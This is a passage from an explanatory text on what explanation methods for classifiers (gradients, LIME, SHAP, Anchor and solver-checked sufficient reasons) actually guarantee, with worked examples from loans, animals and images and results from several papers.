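- Giving the variables some other values would prevent the outcome, possibly while certain further variables keep their actual values.
- No smaller part of the set meets the condition about preventing the outcome.

The clause about further variables handles cases with a backup cause. For example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. If Suzy had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway. But if we hold fixed that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, the bottle stays whole without Suzy's throw, so her throw is an actual cause.

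A classifier's features usually do not influence each other in this way. Kelly and Chockler (2025) prove in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* that when features do not, the actual causes of a label are the same as its contrastive explanations. The pit viper's backbone is an actual cause of its label by itself, while its tail and venom are an actual cause only together.

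A *sufficient cause* has to meet four conditions:

- The variables have the stated values, and the outcome occurs.
- At least one of those values is part of an actual cause.
- Setting the variables to those values produces the outcome in every context.
- No smaller part of the set meets all these conditions.

The requirement about every context is "whenever P", where P is a list of fixed values. The requirement about an actual cause is meant to ensure relevance. Chockler and Halpern prove that the actual-cause requirement follows from the other three when the features do not influence each other, every combination of their values is possible, the output depends only on them, and some combination gives a different output.

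Without those assumptions it can fail. In one of their examples, A copies B, and C is true if either A or B is. We can picture B as a switch, A as the lamp it controls, and C as an alarm that sounds when either is on. When all three are on, "the lamp is on" is minimal and guarantees the alarm. But turning off the lamp alone does not stop the alarm, while turning off the switch does, so the switch by itself is an actual cause and the lamp is not part of one.

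Chockler and Halpern define an *explanation* relative to a chosen set of contexts, which serves the same purpose as D. Setting the variables to the explanation's values must produce the outcome in every context in the set. Kelly and Chockler prove that these explanations are exactly the minimal sufficient reasons when the set contains all possible contexts.

Testing an explanation in far fewer contexts supports a much weaker claim. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool called ReX that uses a single context, in which a fixed masking value replaces every pixel outside the explanation. ReX estimates how much each pixel matters, then restores pixels to the masked image in that order until the original label returns. On average, its explanations contained 3% to 5% of the image. But the test shows only that these pixels are enough to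 produce the label against that one background.

In an example from Kelly and Chockler, changing the background changes the label. A small set of pixels was enough for the network ResNet50 to label a masked photograph "ladybug". When they restored a few more pixels from the same photograph (the paper gives the number as both 10 and 20), the label changed to "newt", even though the network labelled the complete photograph "ladybug". The small set of pixels was therefore not a sufficient reason even for masked versions of this one photograph.

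Chockler and Halpern also define partial explanations, which need to meet the requirements only with a certain probability. They point out that this is a problem when one label is rare. Almost all brain scans from a typical population show no tumour, so a single pixel could pass as an explanation of "no tumour" with high probability. They suggest using scans of patients whom doctors already suspect of having a tumour, and requiring probabilities very close to 1.

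### Counterfactual meanings of "because"

"Because of P" can also mean "if P had been false, the label would have been different". On an account that goes back to the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, such a conditional is true if its second half holds in all the closest possible worlds where its first half holds. Ignatiev and colleagues, in their 2026 work on counterfactual explanations, build on a version for classifiers in which the possible worlds are inputs and the distance between two inputs is the number of features on which they differ.

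The closest input to the pit viper that lacks a backbone differs from it only in that trait and gets the label "invertebrate". So without a backbone, the pit viper would not have been labelled "reptile". It would still have got that label without a tail, because its venom keeps the label the same.

A conditional of this kind is about nearby inputs where P is false, not the other inputs where P is true, so it does not imply "whenever P".

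Ignatiev and colleagues define a *closest-world* explanation as a list of all the nearest inputs that get a different label, joined by "or". The pit viper has five such inputs, one for each trait that can change its label by itself. The list leaves out the input with both the tail and the venom removed, because that takes two changes. For tree-based models of 21 data sets, the longest completed list had 17,697 inputs, and the researchers' program did not finish within five minutes for 428 of 3,755 predictions.

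They therefore propose the stronger kind of explanation mentioned earlier, which states the new values and which other features must stay fixed. They call it a *conjunctive counterfactual explanation*, and it guarantees a different label whatever values the remaining features take. The method has three steps, which we can follow for the pit viper:

1. Find a contrastive explanation and an altered input that demonstrates it. Adding feathers to the pit viper changes its label to "bird".
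2. Find a minimal sufficient reason for the altered input's label. For the feathered pit viper, this is "feathers and no milk", because only the mammal score for milk, 0.3615, can beat the bird score for feathers, 0.2853.
3. Separate the features that changed from those that must stay fixed. The result is that if the pit viper had feathers and still had no milk, it would get "bird" whatever its other traits were.

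This covers 49,152 inputs. The method relies on the fact that any sufficient reason for the new label must include every changed feature. If a sufficient reason left one out, we could undo that change and keep the new label, so a smaller change to the original input would have been enough. This can't happen, because a contrastive explanation is minimal.

A conjunctive counterfactual explanation therefore contains a "whenever" claim, but about the label the input did not get. For example, whenever an animal has feathers and does not produce milk, the classifier labels it a bird.

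The number of inputs such a claim covers varies a lot between models. In the tree-based models, 58.3% of features were free to take any value on average, and only 0.2% of the explanations covered only the altered input. Ignatiev and colleagues also tested neural networks with two hidden layers of 16 and 8 units, where only 17.4% of features were free and 21.8% of the explanations covered only the altered input. Choosing altered inputs for which the new label won by a larger margin raised the share of free features to 22.2% and lowered the share of single-input explanations to 11.8%.

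### Which meanings commit the speaker to "whenever P"

| Meaning of "because of P" | What it implies about other inputs |
|---|---|
| P is the whole reason | Every input in D with P gets y |
| P is a sufficient cause | Every input with P gets y |
| P is an explanation relative to a set of contexts | P guarantees y in those contexts, which may be a single masked image |
| P is an INUS condition | Inputs with P get y if they also meet the unstated conditions |
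| P is an actual cause, or the label would have been different without P | Nothing about other inputs with P |

"Because of P" can mean that P is the whole reason or only part of it, and the speaker's response to a counterexample often shows which. Suppose a loan officer says that an applicant got a bad rating because of a score of 640, and someone then finds another applicant with the same score and a good rating. If the officer meant that the score was the whole reason, the explanation was wrong. If the officer answers that the second applicant had no debts, the score was only part of the reason. The officer can then add the debts to P and claim that every applicant with that score and those debts gets a bad rating, which someone can again prove or refute.

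## What feature scores and sampled rules establish

A loan officer who cites a credit score as the reason for a rating probably got that reason from an explanation tool. What the tool calculated determines whether the officer can apply the reason to the next applicant.

### Gradients and saliency maps

The *gradient* of a label's score gives, for each feature, the rate at which the score changes when only that feature changes very slightly. The saliency maps in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* show the size of this rate for every pixel, so the brightest areas are where a small change would affect the score most.

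The small network with three inputs and two ReLU units illustrates why a gradient does not support a "whenever" claim. The score for c₁ is h₁ − 4h₂. For the input (1, 1, 3), h₂ is 0 and stays at 0 under small changes, so the score near this input is 2x₁ + x₃ and the gradient is (2, 0, 1). The two features with non-zero gradient entries happen to form a sufficient reason, because x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 3 guarantee c₁.

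For the input (1, 1, 1), the label is again c₁ and the gradient is again (2, 0, 1). But if x₂ rises from 1 to 4, h₂ becomes 2, the score falls from 3 to −5 and the label changes to c₂. So x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 1 are not a sufficient reason. The gradients are identical in the two cases, so they can't be used to tell the cases apart.

In a ReLU network, the gradient describes the calculation only until the input changes enough to switch some unit on or off, but a "whenever" claim covers inputs far beyond that point.

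Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2019), in *Can I Trust the Explainer?*, mention a basic check that Adebayo and colleagues devised for saliency methods. A method should give different explanations for a trained network than for one with randomized weights or training data. Passing this check shows that the explanation depends on what the network has learned, but it doesn't show that the highlighted pixels guarantee the label.

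### LIME and SHAP

LIME accounts for larger changes because it fits a weighted sum to the classifier's outputs on many altered copies of the input, and it gives the weights as the explanation. It typically uses 5,000 copies for tabular data, according to *MaNtLE* (2023).

LIME fits a weighted sum of features to match the classifier as closely as it can on average, mostly near one input. If the match were exact on every input, you could calculate from the weights which features guarantee the label, but an average match doesn't allow this. Ribeiro and colleagues note in their Anchors paper that you also cannot tell from LIME's weights how good the match is or how far from the input it extends.

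SHAP is based on the Shapley value, which comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among the players who earned it together. Let w(S) be the classifier's average output when the features in S keep their values from v and the others vary. A feature's contribution to S is the amount by which w(S) changes when that feature joins S. Its Shapley value is the average of these contributions over all orders in which the features could join. For n features, the value of feature i is

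Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [w(S with i) − w(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. Calculating this exactly is usually too slow, so SHAP approximates it.

Camburu and colleagues illustrate the averaging with an invented model that scores film reviews by the first phrase it finds, checking for "very good" (0.9), then "nice" (0.7), then "good" (0.6). A review with none of these gets 0. A review that contains "good" and "nice" but not "very" scores 0.7 because of "nice". Adding "nice" first raises the score by 0.7, and adding it after "good" raises the score by 0.1, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.4. Adding "good" first raises the score by 0.6, and adding it after "nice" changes nothing, so its value is 0.3, although the model never tested for "good" in this review.

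In a review that contains both "nice" and "very good", the values are 0.417 for "good", 0.367 for "nice" and 0.116 for "very". The review's score of 0.9 depended only on "very good", yet "nice" has about three times the value of "very". These values are correct as averages over altered reviews, but they do not show which words determined the score of the original review.

A feature can even get the highest Shapley value without belonging to any minimal sufficient reason. In *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, Marques-Silva (2023) describes a classifier with four yes-or-no features that answers "yes" when the fourth is true and exactly two of the first three are true. When all four are true, the answer is "no". The values of the first three features guarantee this answer whatever the fourth is, and they form the only minimal sufficient reason for it. With "yes" counted as 1 and "no"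 as 0, the exact Shapley values are −0.12 for each of the first three features and 0.17 for the fourth.

Someone who picked the feature with the largest value would give "the fourth feature is true" as the reason for the "no". Of the eight inputs where the fourth feature is true, three get "yes". A careful reader could tell from the positive sign that this feature pushes towards "yes" on average. But many displays rank features by size alone, and Marques-Silva argues that the order is what matters to a person making a decision.

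Camburu and colleagues also tested these tools on a real neural network that predicts ratings from beer reviews. It selects some of the words in a review, then calculates the rating from those words alone. The researchers kept only reviews for which the network, when given just the selected words, selected all of them again. This guarantees that removing all the other words leaves the rating unchanged. They also identified words whose removal changed the rating by at least 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

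A correct ranking would put these influential words above all the words that made no difference. Across the ratings for appearance, aroma and palate, LIME put at least one word in the wrong order in 14% to 32% of reviews, and SHAP in 9% to 17%. The top-ranked word made no difference in about 3% to 15% of reviews for LIME and 3% to 5% for SHAP. These are errors only if we read the scores as showing which words the network used for that review, and Camburu and colleagues acknowledge that LIME and SHAP have a different aim.

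A list of feature scores can have counterexamples only after someone turns it into a predicate, for example by fixing the three highest-scoring features. Neither tool checks whether that predicate guarantees the label.

### How Anchor builds a rule

Anchor does return a predicate, and it judges each candidate rule A by two quantities:

- *Precision* is the probability that a random variant of the input gets the original label, given that the variant satisfies A.
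- *Coverage* is the probability that a random variant satisfies A.

Precision usually can't be calculated exactly, so Anchor estimates it from samples. It accepts a rule A if Pr(precision of A ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ. Ribeiro and colleagues set both the threshold, τ, and the confidence, 1 − δ, to 0.95. The label should therefore stay the same in at least 95% of variants, and the procedure should be right about this at least 95% of the time.

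The search has four steps:

1. Start with the empty rule, which every input satisfies.
2. Make new candidates by adding one more condition that is true of the explained input.
3. Sample variants that satisfy the candidates, run the classifier on them and keep the candidates with the highest estimated precision. Ribeiro and colleagues kept ten.
4. If any candidate's precision is above the threshold with enough confidence, return the one with the greatest coverage. Otherwise go back to step 2.

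To save time, the third step draws more samples only where they help to decide which candidates are best.

The search always ends, because a rule that lists all the input's values has a precision of 1. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) notes that, for the same reason, the rule is not guaranteed to be short. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year gave one man a probability of 57%. Almost any change to his details therefore altered the prediction, and Anchor's rule for him had nine conditions.

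A rule can also be empty. The documentation for Alibi, a software library with its own version of Anchor, warns that this can happen when one label is much more common than the others. If 96% of variants get the label "good loan", the empty rule already meets the threshold. The library may also return a rule that misses the threshold, because it groups numbers into ranges and sometimes no combination of ranges is precise enough.

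Precision and coverage both depend on how the tool draws its variants, so "95% precision" has no definite meaning unless the variants are specified. For tables, Ribeiro and colleagues keep the values that the rule mentions and copy the rest from a random row of real data. For text, they replace words outside the rule with similar words of the same grammatical type. For images, they keep the patches in the rule and put another picture behind them, which they admit is quite unrealistic. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) reports that Anchor's public code for text differs from the paper. The code draws variants in another way and looks for the shortest rule instead of the one with the greatest coverage.

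### What the samples rule out

Suppose a rule leaves 20 yes-or-no features free, so that 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 inputs satisfy it, and the tool is equally likely to draw any of them. The rule can then have up to 52,428 counterexamples with a precision of at least 95%, and up to 1,048 with a precision of at least 99.9%.

A test can also find no counterexamples when many exist. If a fraction p of the inputs are counterexamples, the probability that n independent samples include none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 1,000, this probability is 5% when p is about 0.3%. So if a thousand samples include no counterexamples, we can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.3% of the inputs are counterexamples. That could still be about 3,100 of the 1,048,576 inputs. If there were only one counterexample, a thousand samples would have about a 0.1% chance of finding it.

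The bound is roughly 3/n for n samples, so more samples lower it but never to zero. Bringing it below one input in 2²⁰ would take about 3.1 million samples, three times as many as there are inputs. Checking every input would take less computation and would prove whether the explanation holds for all of them.

Sampling also takes time. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *MAnchors*, report that Anchor can take several hours to explain a single input in some settings, mostly because of sampling. Their faster version gives the same guarantee as Anchor but starts from rules it found for similar inputs. It needed 87% fewer samples when they used it to explain Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters.

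The bound applies only to the distribution that produced the samples. Suppose the rule "a FICO score of 649 or less means a bad loan" fails only for applicants without debts, who make up 1% of the low-scoring applicants in the lender's data. The rule then has a precision of 99%. At a branch where 40% of low-scoring applicants have no debts, the same rule for the same classifier has a precision of 60%. If the sampling method never produces a certain combination of values, no number of samples will reveal a counterexample with that combination.

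### Checking the rules with a solver

Ignatiev and colleagues found exceptions to most of Anchor's rules by using a *solver* instead of samples. A solver is a program that takes a set of logical constraints and either finds values that satisfy them all or proves that none exist. For each rule, one call to the solver either returns a counterexample or proves that the rule holds for the whole feature space.

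They trained tree-based models with XGBoost on five data sets, using 50 trees per label, each with up to three tests in a row. The data sets cover income ("adult"), bad loans ("lending"), reoffending ("recidivism" and "compas") and credit risk ("german"). They used Anchor and LIME to explain the model's prediction for every distinct row.

This comparison required a set of features from LIME, and the number of features LIME reports must be set in advance. The researchers first computed a minimal sufficient reason for the same input and used its size as that number. They then interpreted LIME's output as a claim that the values of the reported features guarantee the label.

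| Data set | Rows explained | Anchor: share with a counterexample | LIME: share with a counterexample | Average features in Anchor's rule | Average features in a minimal sufficient reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 5,579 | 80.5% | 61.3% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Lending | 4,414 | 3.0% | 24.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Recidivism | 3,696 | 99.4% | 94.1% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| Compas | 778 | 84.4% | 71.9% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
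| German | 1,000 | 99.7% | 85.3% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

Lending appears to be the exception because one or two features are usually enough to guarantee a label there, and Anchor finds them (see the last two columns). On the german data, a guarantee takes nine features on average, but Anchor usually stops after about two because the label already stays the same often enough. LIME did better than Anchor on four data sets, but it had the advantage of being given the number of features to name.

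Most of the explanations without counterexamples were also minimal. The main exceptions were LIME's, which held but included an unnecessary feature for 20.6% of the compas rows and 14.6% of the german ones.

The check took less than 0.2 seconds on average for four of the data sets and 1.3 seconds for the german data set. Ignatiev and colleagues also repaired rules that failed. Their program starts with all the input's values and drops every feature it can without allowing a counterexample, trying the features in Anchor's rule last. The result is a minimal sufficient reason that tends to keep what was useful in the original rule. *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (2021) proposes a similar repair for text, which adds the fewest words needed to make an explanation from LIME or Anchor hold for every permitted change to the other words.

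The table shows the percentage of rules with at least one counterexample, so a rule with a single exception counts the same as one that fails half the time. Any combination of feature values can also serve as a counterexample, whether or not it could occur in practice. Marques-Silva accepts this as a possible criticism, and notes that results were less negative on average in a later test that accounted for links between features.

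### Anchor compared with networks that explain themselves

These models were tree-based. In *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring*, Bassan, Gur and colleagues (2025) tested Anchor on neural networks that predict the next step in a business process, such as handling a loan application. They compared it with networks they had trained to give a reason with each prediction.

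During training, such a network predicts the next step and marks the features that are supposed to be enough for this prediction. The training program then replaces the unmarked features with random values and runs the network again. It penalizes the network for changing its prediction and for marking many features.

Bassan and colleagues tested the explanations by drawing the unmarked features from a uniform distribution, and counted how many explanations they could verify as sufficient this way. They gave Anchor ten minutes per prediction.

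| Records | Anchor: finished in time | Anchor: passed, of those finished | Self-explaining network: passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software help desk | 95.3% | 16.5% | 73.7% |
| Loan applications | 25.6% | 16.2% | 63.5% |
| IT incidents at Volvo | 4.3% | 52.2% | 60.6% |
| Loan offers | 100% | 8.8% | 80.8% |

The last column gives results for the training settings that favoured longer explanations. With a wider choice of settings, the figures ranged from 41% to 67%. The self-explaining networks produced a reason in under a hundredth of a second, while Anchor took between 18 and 291 seconds on average. The self-explaining networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks, except on loan offers, where accuracy fell from 75.5% to about 71%.

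The two methods explained different networks, so some of the gap may come from the networks rather than the explanations. Anchor may also have scored lower because the test drew variants uniformly, which is not how Anchor normally draws them. The test checked only samples, so an explanation that passed could still have counterexamples. Training a network to give sufficient reasons made such reasons much more common, but between a fifth and two fifths of the explanations still failed even this sampled test.

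### What Anchor promised

Ribeiro and colleagues define an anchor as a rule such that changes to the other features "do not matter", and Marques-Silva bases his criticism on this definition. Taken literally, it applies to every input that satisfies the rule, and the solver found counterexamples for most of the rules on four data sets.

The next sentence of the Anchor paper says that the prediction is "(almost) always the same" when the rule applies, and the formal definition requires only that the rule be sufficient with high probability. A rule can therefore have a counterexample and still meet the definition.

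There is good evidence that Anchor meets this weaker guarantee on ordinary data. Ribeiro and colleagues applied its rules to test data from the same sources and found that they predicted the classifier's label correctly 93.4% to 99.7% of the time on average, depending on the data and the model. Applying LIME's weights to every case would have predicted it correctly 65.7% to 81% of the time. *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024) reports another comparison, on tree-based models, in which all of Anchor's rules exceeded the 95% threshold and sufficient reasons computed by a logic-based tool almost always reached 100%.

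*Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), an earlier version of the work, already aimed to help people predict what a model will do. It judged explanations by how often people think they can predict the model and how often they are right. In the later paper, 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course predicted a model's answers on new cases, and could say "I don't know". Depending on the task, they were right in 93% to 100% of the predictions they made after seeing one of Anchor's rules, and in 57.5% to 98.1% after seeing one LIME explanation. They also made fewer predictions with Anchor. On the income data, for example, they answered 43% of the cases with Anchor and 89% with LIME, because they could see when Anchor's rule did not apply.

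So the experiment with the solver shows that Anchor's rules are often not sufficient reasons, but it does not show that Anchor is broken. Alibi's version returns each rule with its estimated precision and examples of inputs that satisfy the rule but get another label. A lender could show both to the loan officer to make this limit clear.

Because Anchor's rules allow exceptions, two of them can apply to the same input and predict different labels. Ribeiro and colleagues think this is unlikely, and suggest investigating further and perhaps raising the threshold if it happens. It cannot happen with sufficient reasons for the same domain, because the classifier would have to give one input two labels.

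### Making "most inputs" exact

Sufficient reasons are often long, and *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) notes that many researchers consider the requirement too strict. One response is to allow exceptions but state exactly how many. A set of features S is a *probabilistic sufficient reason* with threshold δ if

Pr(f(x) = y | x matches v on S) ≥ δ.

Here δ is the required share of inputs, τ in Anchor's notation. When δ is 1 and every input has nonzero probability, this is an ordinary sufficient reason. The probability on the left is Anchor's precision, as an exact value rather than an estimate.

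*On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (Izza, Huang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of a decision tree with three features and 32 possible inputs. For one input, the values of the first and third features guarantee the label the tree gives it. Sixteen possible inputs share the third feature's value, and 15 of them (93.75%) get that label. With a threshold of 93%, the reason can therefore use the third feature alone, with one known exception.

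Adding a feature to a sufficient reason leaves it sufficient, but adding one to a probabilistic reason can weaken it. Suppose a classifier answers "true" when a or b is 1, and each of the four inputs is equally likely. For the input a = 0, b = 1, the answer is "true":

| Features fixed | Inputs left | Share that get "true" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3/4 |
| a = 0 | 2 | 1/2 |
| b = 1 | 2 | 1 |
| a = 0 and b = 1 | 1 | 1 |

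Fixing no features meets the 70% threshold, but fixing a does not. The value a = 0 counts against the answer "true", so fixing it removes a larger share of the inputs that get "true" than of the others.

This makes short reasons harder to find. For an ordinary sufficient reason, a program can try dropping each feature in turn, and when it can drop no more, the result is minimal. For a probabilistic one, the program may stop too early. Suppose two features have three possible values each, and a classifier answers "yes" when both match v or when neither does. Five of the nine inputs get "yes", so with a threshold of 50% the empty set is already enough. But a program that starts with both features fixed cannot drop either, because with only one fixed, just one of the three possible inputs gets "yes". Izza and colleagues found that such cases are rare for the types of classifier they tested,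 which did not include neural networks.

*Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021) avoids the problem by instead limiting the probability that an input both matches v on S and gets another label. Adding a feature to S can never increase this probability. In the example with a and b, it is 1/4 when nothing is fixed, still 1/4 when a is fixed, and 0 when b is fixed. But it is also small whenever few inputs match v on S. If a reason fixes ten yes-or-no features, only one input in 1,024 matches it under uniform sampling, so the probability is below 0.1% even if the reason fails for half of the matching inputs.

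Allowing exceptions does not make the calculation easier in general. One counterexample refutes an ordinary sufficient reason, but a program may have to count every counterexample to check a probabilistic one exactly. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* reports that deciding whether a probabilistic reason of a given size exists is NP^PP-hard for neural networks. Roughly, a program has to search through possible sets of features and count inputs for each one. For decision trees, Izza and colleagues can quickly find a set from which no single feature can be dropped. For a large neural network, the practical option is usually to estimate the probability from samples, with the limits already described.

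### When most inputs are enough

A high probability is enough when the next cases come from the same source as the samples and a single mistake does little harm. A loan officer who uses a rule with 95% precision to guess how the model will rate the next 200 applicants it covers should expect about ten wrong guesses. That may be acceptable if the officer only wants to know which applications to look at first. A proof would take more work and probably give a longer rule that covers fewer applicants.

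A rule that holds for most inputs is not enough when someone is looking for the exceptions. Suppose a bank's model flags a payment as fraud, and the explanation is that the account is less than a month old. If this rule has a precision of 95%, a fraudster with a new account who tries 20 random variations of a payment has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. Testing the rule on a thousand random samples without finding an exception still cannot rule out a failure rate of 0.3%, and at that rate, at least one of a thousand attempts would get through with a probability of 95%. A fraudster who learns from each attempt would need fewer.

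Random tests can miss rare, dangerous cases even without an adversary. Suppose the safety engineer tests the car's vision network on a thousand random scenes with the shape in the lane and finds no failure. If one such scene in 10,000 shows a child on an unlit road, there is about a 90% chance that the test includes none of these, so the network could pass even if it mislabels every one.

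## Which inputs the word "all" covers

A proof covers the child on the unlit road only if the domain D includes that scene. If D excludes it, the car can fail there even though the proof is correct.

The claim that every x in D with property P gets the label y is logically the same as a claim about the whole feature space F:

For every x in F, if x is in D and P(x) is true, then f(x) = y.

The full reason is therefore always "P, and the input is in D". A smaller domain D makes it easier to prove that a short P is sufficient, but only because part of the condition has moved from the stated reason P into the choice of D, where a user may not notice it. A proof for one domain also holds for every part of that domain, and a counterexample in one domain refutes the claim for every domain that contains it.

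Researchers mostly use four kinds of domain. Suppose the claim is that everyone with a FICO score of 649 or less gets the rating "bad loan":

| Domain | Low-scoring applicants whom a proof covers | Low-scoring applicants whom it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feature space | Every combination of details that the model accepts, even an impossible one | Only those with values outside the stated ranges |
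| Background knowledge | Every combination that fits a list of rules about applicants | Anyone who breaks one of the rules |
| A ball around one input | People whose other details are almost the same as this applicant's | Nearly everyone else |
| Inputs that occur in practice | The kind of applicant the lender meets | Anyone whom the description of "practice" misses |

### The whole feature space

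*From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) uses this domain in its definition, as is typical. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) does the same for neural networks, with a lower and an upper limit for each feature. Someone has to choose those limits, and the proof does not cover inputs outside them. If the income range stops at $500,000, the proof does not cover an applicant who earns $600,000, even though the program would still rate them.

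Apart from that, this is the strongest guarantee available. It does not depend on where the inputs come from, so it still holds when the lender opens a branch in another city or a fraudster submits an odd combination of details.

If "all" covers every combination of input values, one that cannot occur in reality can rule out an otherwise good reason. In the animal classifier, the sufficient reason for "bird" is "feathers and no milk". No animal has both feathers and milk, so the extra condition is of no use to a zoologist. The problem is worse for images, because most combinations of pixel values look like random noise. Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022) object in *VERIX* that allowing every possible input is neither necessary nor realistic.

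So a successful proof over the whole feature space is easy to interpret. A failed one is harder, because someone has to look at the counterexample and decide whether it matters. The toad does, but an animal with feathers, fins and six legs probably doesn't.

### Background knowledge

Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, proposed ignoring inputs that break known rules. If φ(x) means that x obeys all the rules, the condition on P becomes:

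For every x in F, P(x) → (φ(x) → f(x) = y).

If doctors never prescribe drug A and drug B together, the reason "drug A and not drug B" shortens to "drug A". Likewise, if no animal has both feathers and milk, "feathers" is a sufficient reason for "bird".

The paper's longer example is a classifier that decides which computer science graduates a company should interview. It accepts anyone who took knowledge representation with either logic or probability. One graduate took knowledge representation and logic, and over the whole feature space the reason for the interview is both courses together. But the university requires students who take knowledge representation to also take logic or artificial intelligence, and students who take artificial intelligence to also take probability. Every student who takes knowledge representation therefore also takes logic or probability, so among students who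 obey the rules, knowledge representation alone is a sufficient reason.

Gorji and Rubin prove that every sufficient reason over the whole feature space contains one that is sufficient under the rules, so applying the rules can shorten a reason but never lengthen it. This result depends on ignoring the forbidden inputs. If a program instead gives them all a different label, which may seem just as natural, every forbidden input that satisfies P becomes a counterexample, and the reasons become as long as possible.

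Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, extracted the rules from data. Their program searches for if-then rules that relate features and have no exceptions in the training rows, such as "if the relationship is husband, the status is married" in census data. They made 62 versions of 24 public data sets by dividing numeric features into four, five or six intervals. On each version they trained a decision list (a sequence of if-then rules), a set of boosted trees, and a binarized neural network, whose weights and unit outputs can only be +1 or −1.

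They then measured how often an explanation from LIME, SHAP or Anchor guaranteed the label. For LIME and SHAP, they counted every feature whose score supported the label as part of the explanation. In each cell below, the first figure is for the whole feature space and the second is for the inputs that obey the rules:

| Tool | Decision lists | Boosted trees | Binarized neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
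| LIME | 6.1% → 31.1% | 38.3% → 60.6% | 8.2% → 47.9% |
| SHAP | 49.5% → 91.7% | 72.9% → 93.8% | 58.9% → 95.0% |
| Anchor | 24.0% → 73.9% | 13.9% → 73.0% | 6.6% → 70.1% |

These figures could only go up, because a smaller domain has fewer counterexamples. If D contained only the explained input, all three tools would score 100%. The size of the rise is informative only if the excluded inputs really are impossible. If they are, most of Anchor's failures over the whole feature space, here and in the 2019 tests, may involve people who could not exist. SHAP's high score also calls for some caution, because most of the correct explanations from all three tools were much longer than necessary, and a longer list of features is more likely to guarantee the label.

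Minimal reasons became shorter. For the binarized networks, the smallest reason fell on average from 7.5 features to 3.0 on the "adult" income data and from 7.0 to 4.0 on the "recidivism" data. Contrastive explanations grew from 1.4 features to about 2.2 on the income data, because a change that breaks a rule no longer counts.

### When a mined rule is false

A rule without exceptions in the training rows may have exceptions elsewhere. Yu and colleagues tested such rules on held-out rows, where they were over 99% accurate on average.

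High accuracy on this measure can be misleading because it depends on how many of the held-back rows violate a rule, and only a row that describes a husband can violate "if husband, then married". A rule whose "if" part applies to only 1% of rows is therefore at least 99% accurate even if it is wrong every time it applies.

The program found almost 2,000 rules per data set on average, and an input has to obey all of them to be in D. If each of 2,000 rules fails for 1% of new rows, a new row breaks 20 rules on average. Those violations could all be in the same 1% of rows, or they could be so spread out that hardly any real person is in D.

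Yu and colleagues have a partial answer. A given explanation usually needs only a few of the rules, and their program finds which ones by removing one rule at a time and checking whether the explanation still holds. If an explanation needs three rules, and each fails for 1% of new rows, then at most 3% of new rows break any of them. But if P describes only 5% of the rows, those 3% could be more than half of the people the explanation is about. A user would need to know how often the rules fail among people who satisfy P.

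An example from the same paper shows how an explanation can include an unnecessary feature. A small decision list predicts an income of at least $50,000 for anyone who is married. Of the others, it predicts less than $50,000 for men whose relationship is not "husband", and at least $50,000 for everyone else. A separated man with the relationship "not in family" gets the lower prediction, and the explanation lists his sex, relationship and marital status. But if every man who is "not in family" is separated, "male and not in family" is sufficient, and the explanation can leave out his marital status.

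The rule is false for men who have never married, but the explanation still holds for them because they also get the lower prediction. The rule is also false for a married man who lives apart from his family, and he gets the higher prediction even though he satisfies "male and not in family". A false rule invalidates an explanation only when it excludes an input like this one, which satisfies P but has a different label. The program reports which rules it used, so someone who knows such a man can object to the rule.

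### A reason that counts against the result

Even a true rule can produce a strange reason. Yu and colleagues describe a classifier with three features, a, b and c, each either 0 or 1, that outputs 1 when at least two of them are 1. For the input a = 1, b = 1, c = 0, the classifier outputs 1, and the only minimal sufficient reason over the whole feature space is that a and b are both 1.

Suppose that c votes against a motion only when a and b both support it. Four of the eight possible inputs have c = 0, and this rule excludes three of them:

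| a | b | c | Obeys the rule? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | No | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | No | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | No | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes | 1 |

In the only remaining case, the motion passes. So "c voted against" is now a minimal sufficient reason for the motion passing, although a vote against can never help a motion to pass. The proof is correct, and anyone who knows the rule and sees c vote against can safely predict the result. The vote is good evidence of the result but did not produce it, just as the length of the flagpole's shadow is evidence of the flagpole's height but does not cause it.

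Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, show that the number of such reasons can be very large. Suppose a classifier copies one feature, and that feature is 1 exactly when at least ten of twenty other features are 1. When all twenty are 1, any ten of them form a minimal sufficient reason. That makes 184,756 reasons, in addition to the copied feature itself.

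They fix this by comparing the inputs that each reason covers. If every allowed input that satisfies one reason also satisfies another, and the other covers more, they discard the narrower one. In the three-vote example, "a voted for" is also sufficient under the rule about c. It covers three allowed inputs, including the only one where c voted against, so they discard "c voted against". In the copying example, only the copied feature remains.

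The comparison makes the calculation harder. Checking whether a set of values is sufficient means searching for one counterexample, while checking that no other reason covers more also means searching through the rival reasons. Cooper and Amgoud prove that this second problem belongs to a class that computer scientists believe to be harder. The comparison also doesn't help when two reasons cover exactly the same allowed inputs. If every rich applicant and no other applicant has a platinum card, comparing coverage can't show which of the two facts the classifier uses.

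### Inputs close to the explained one

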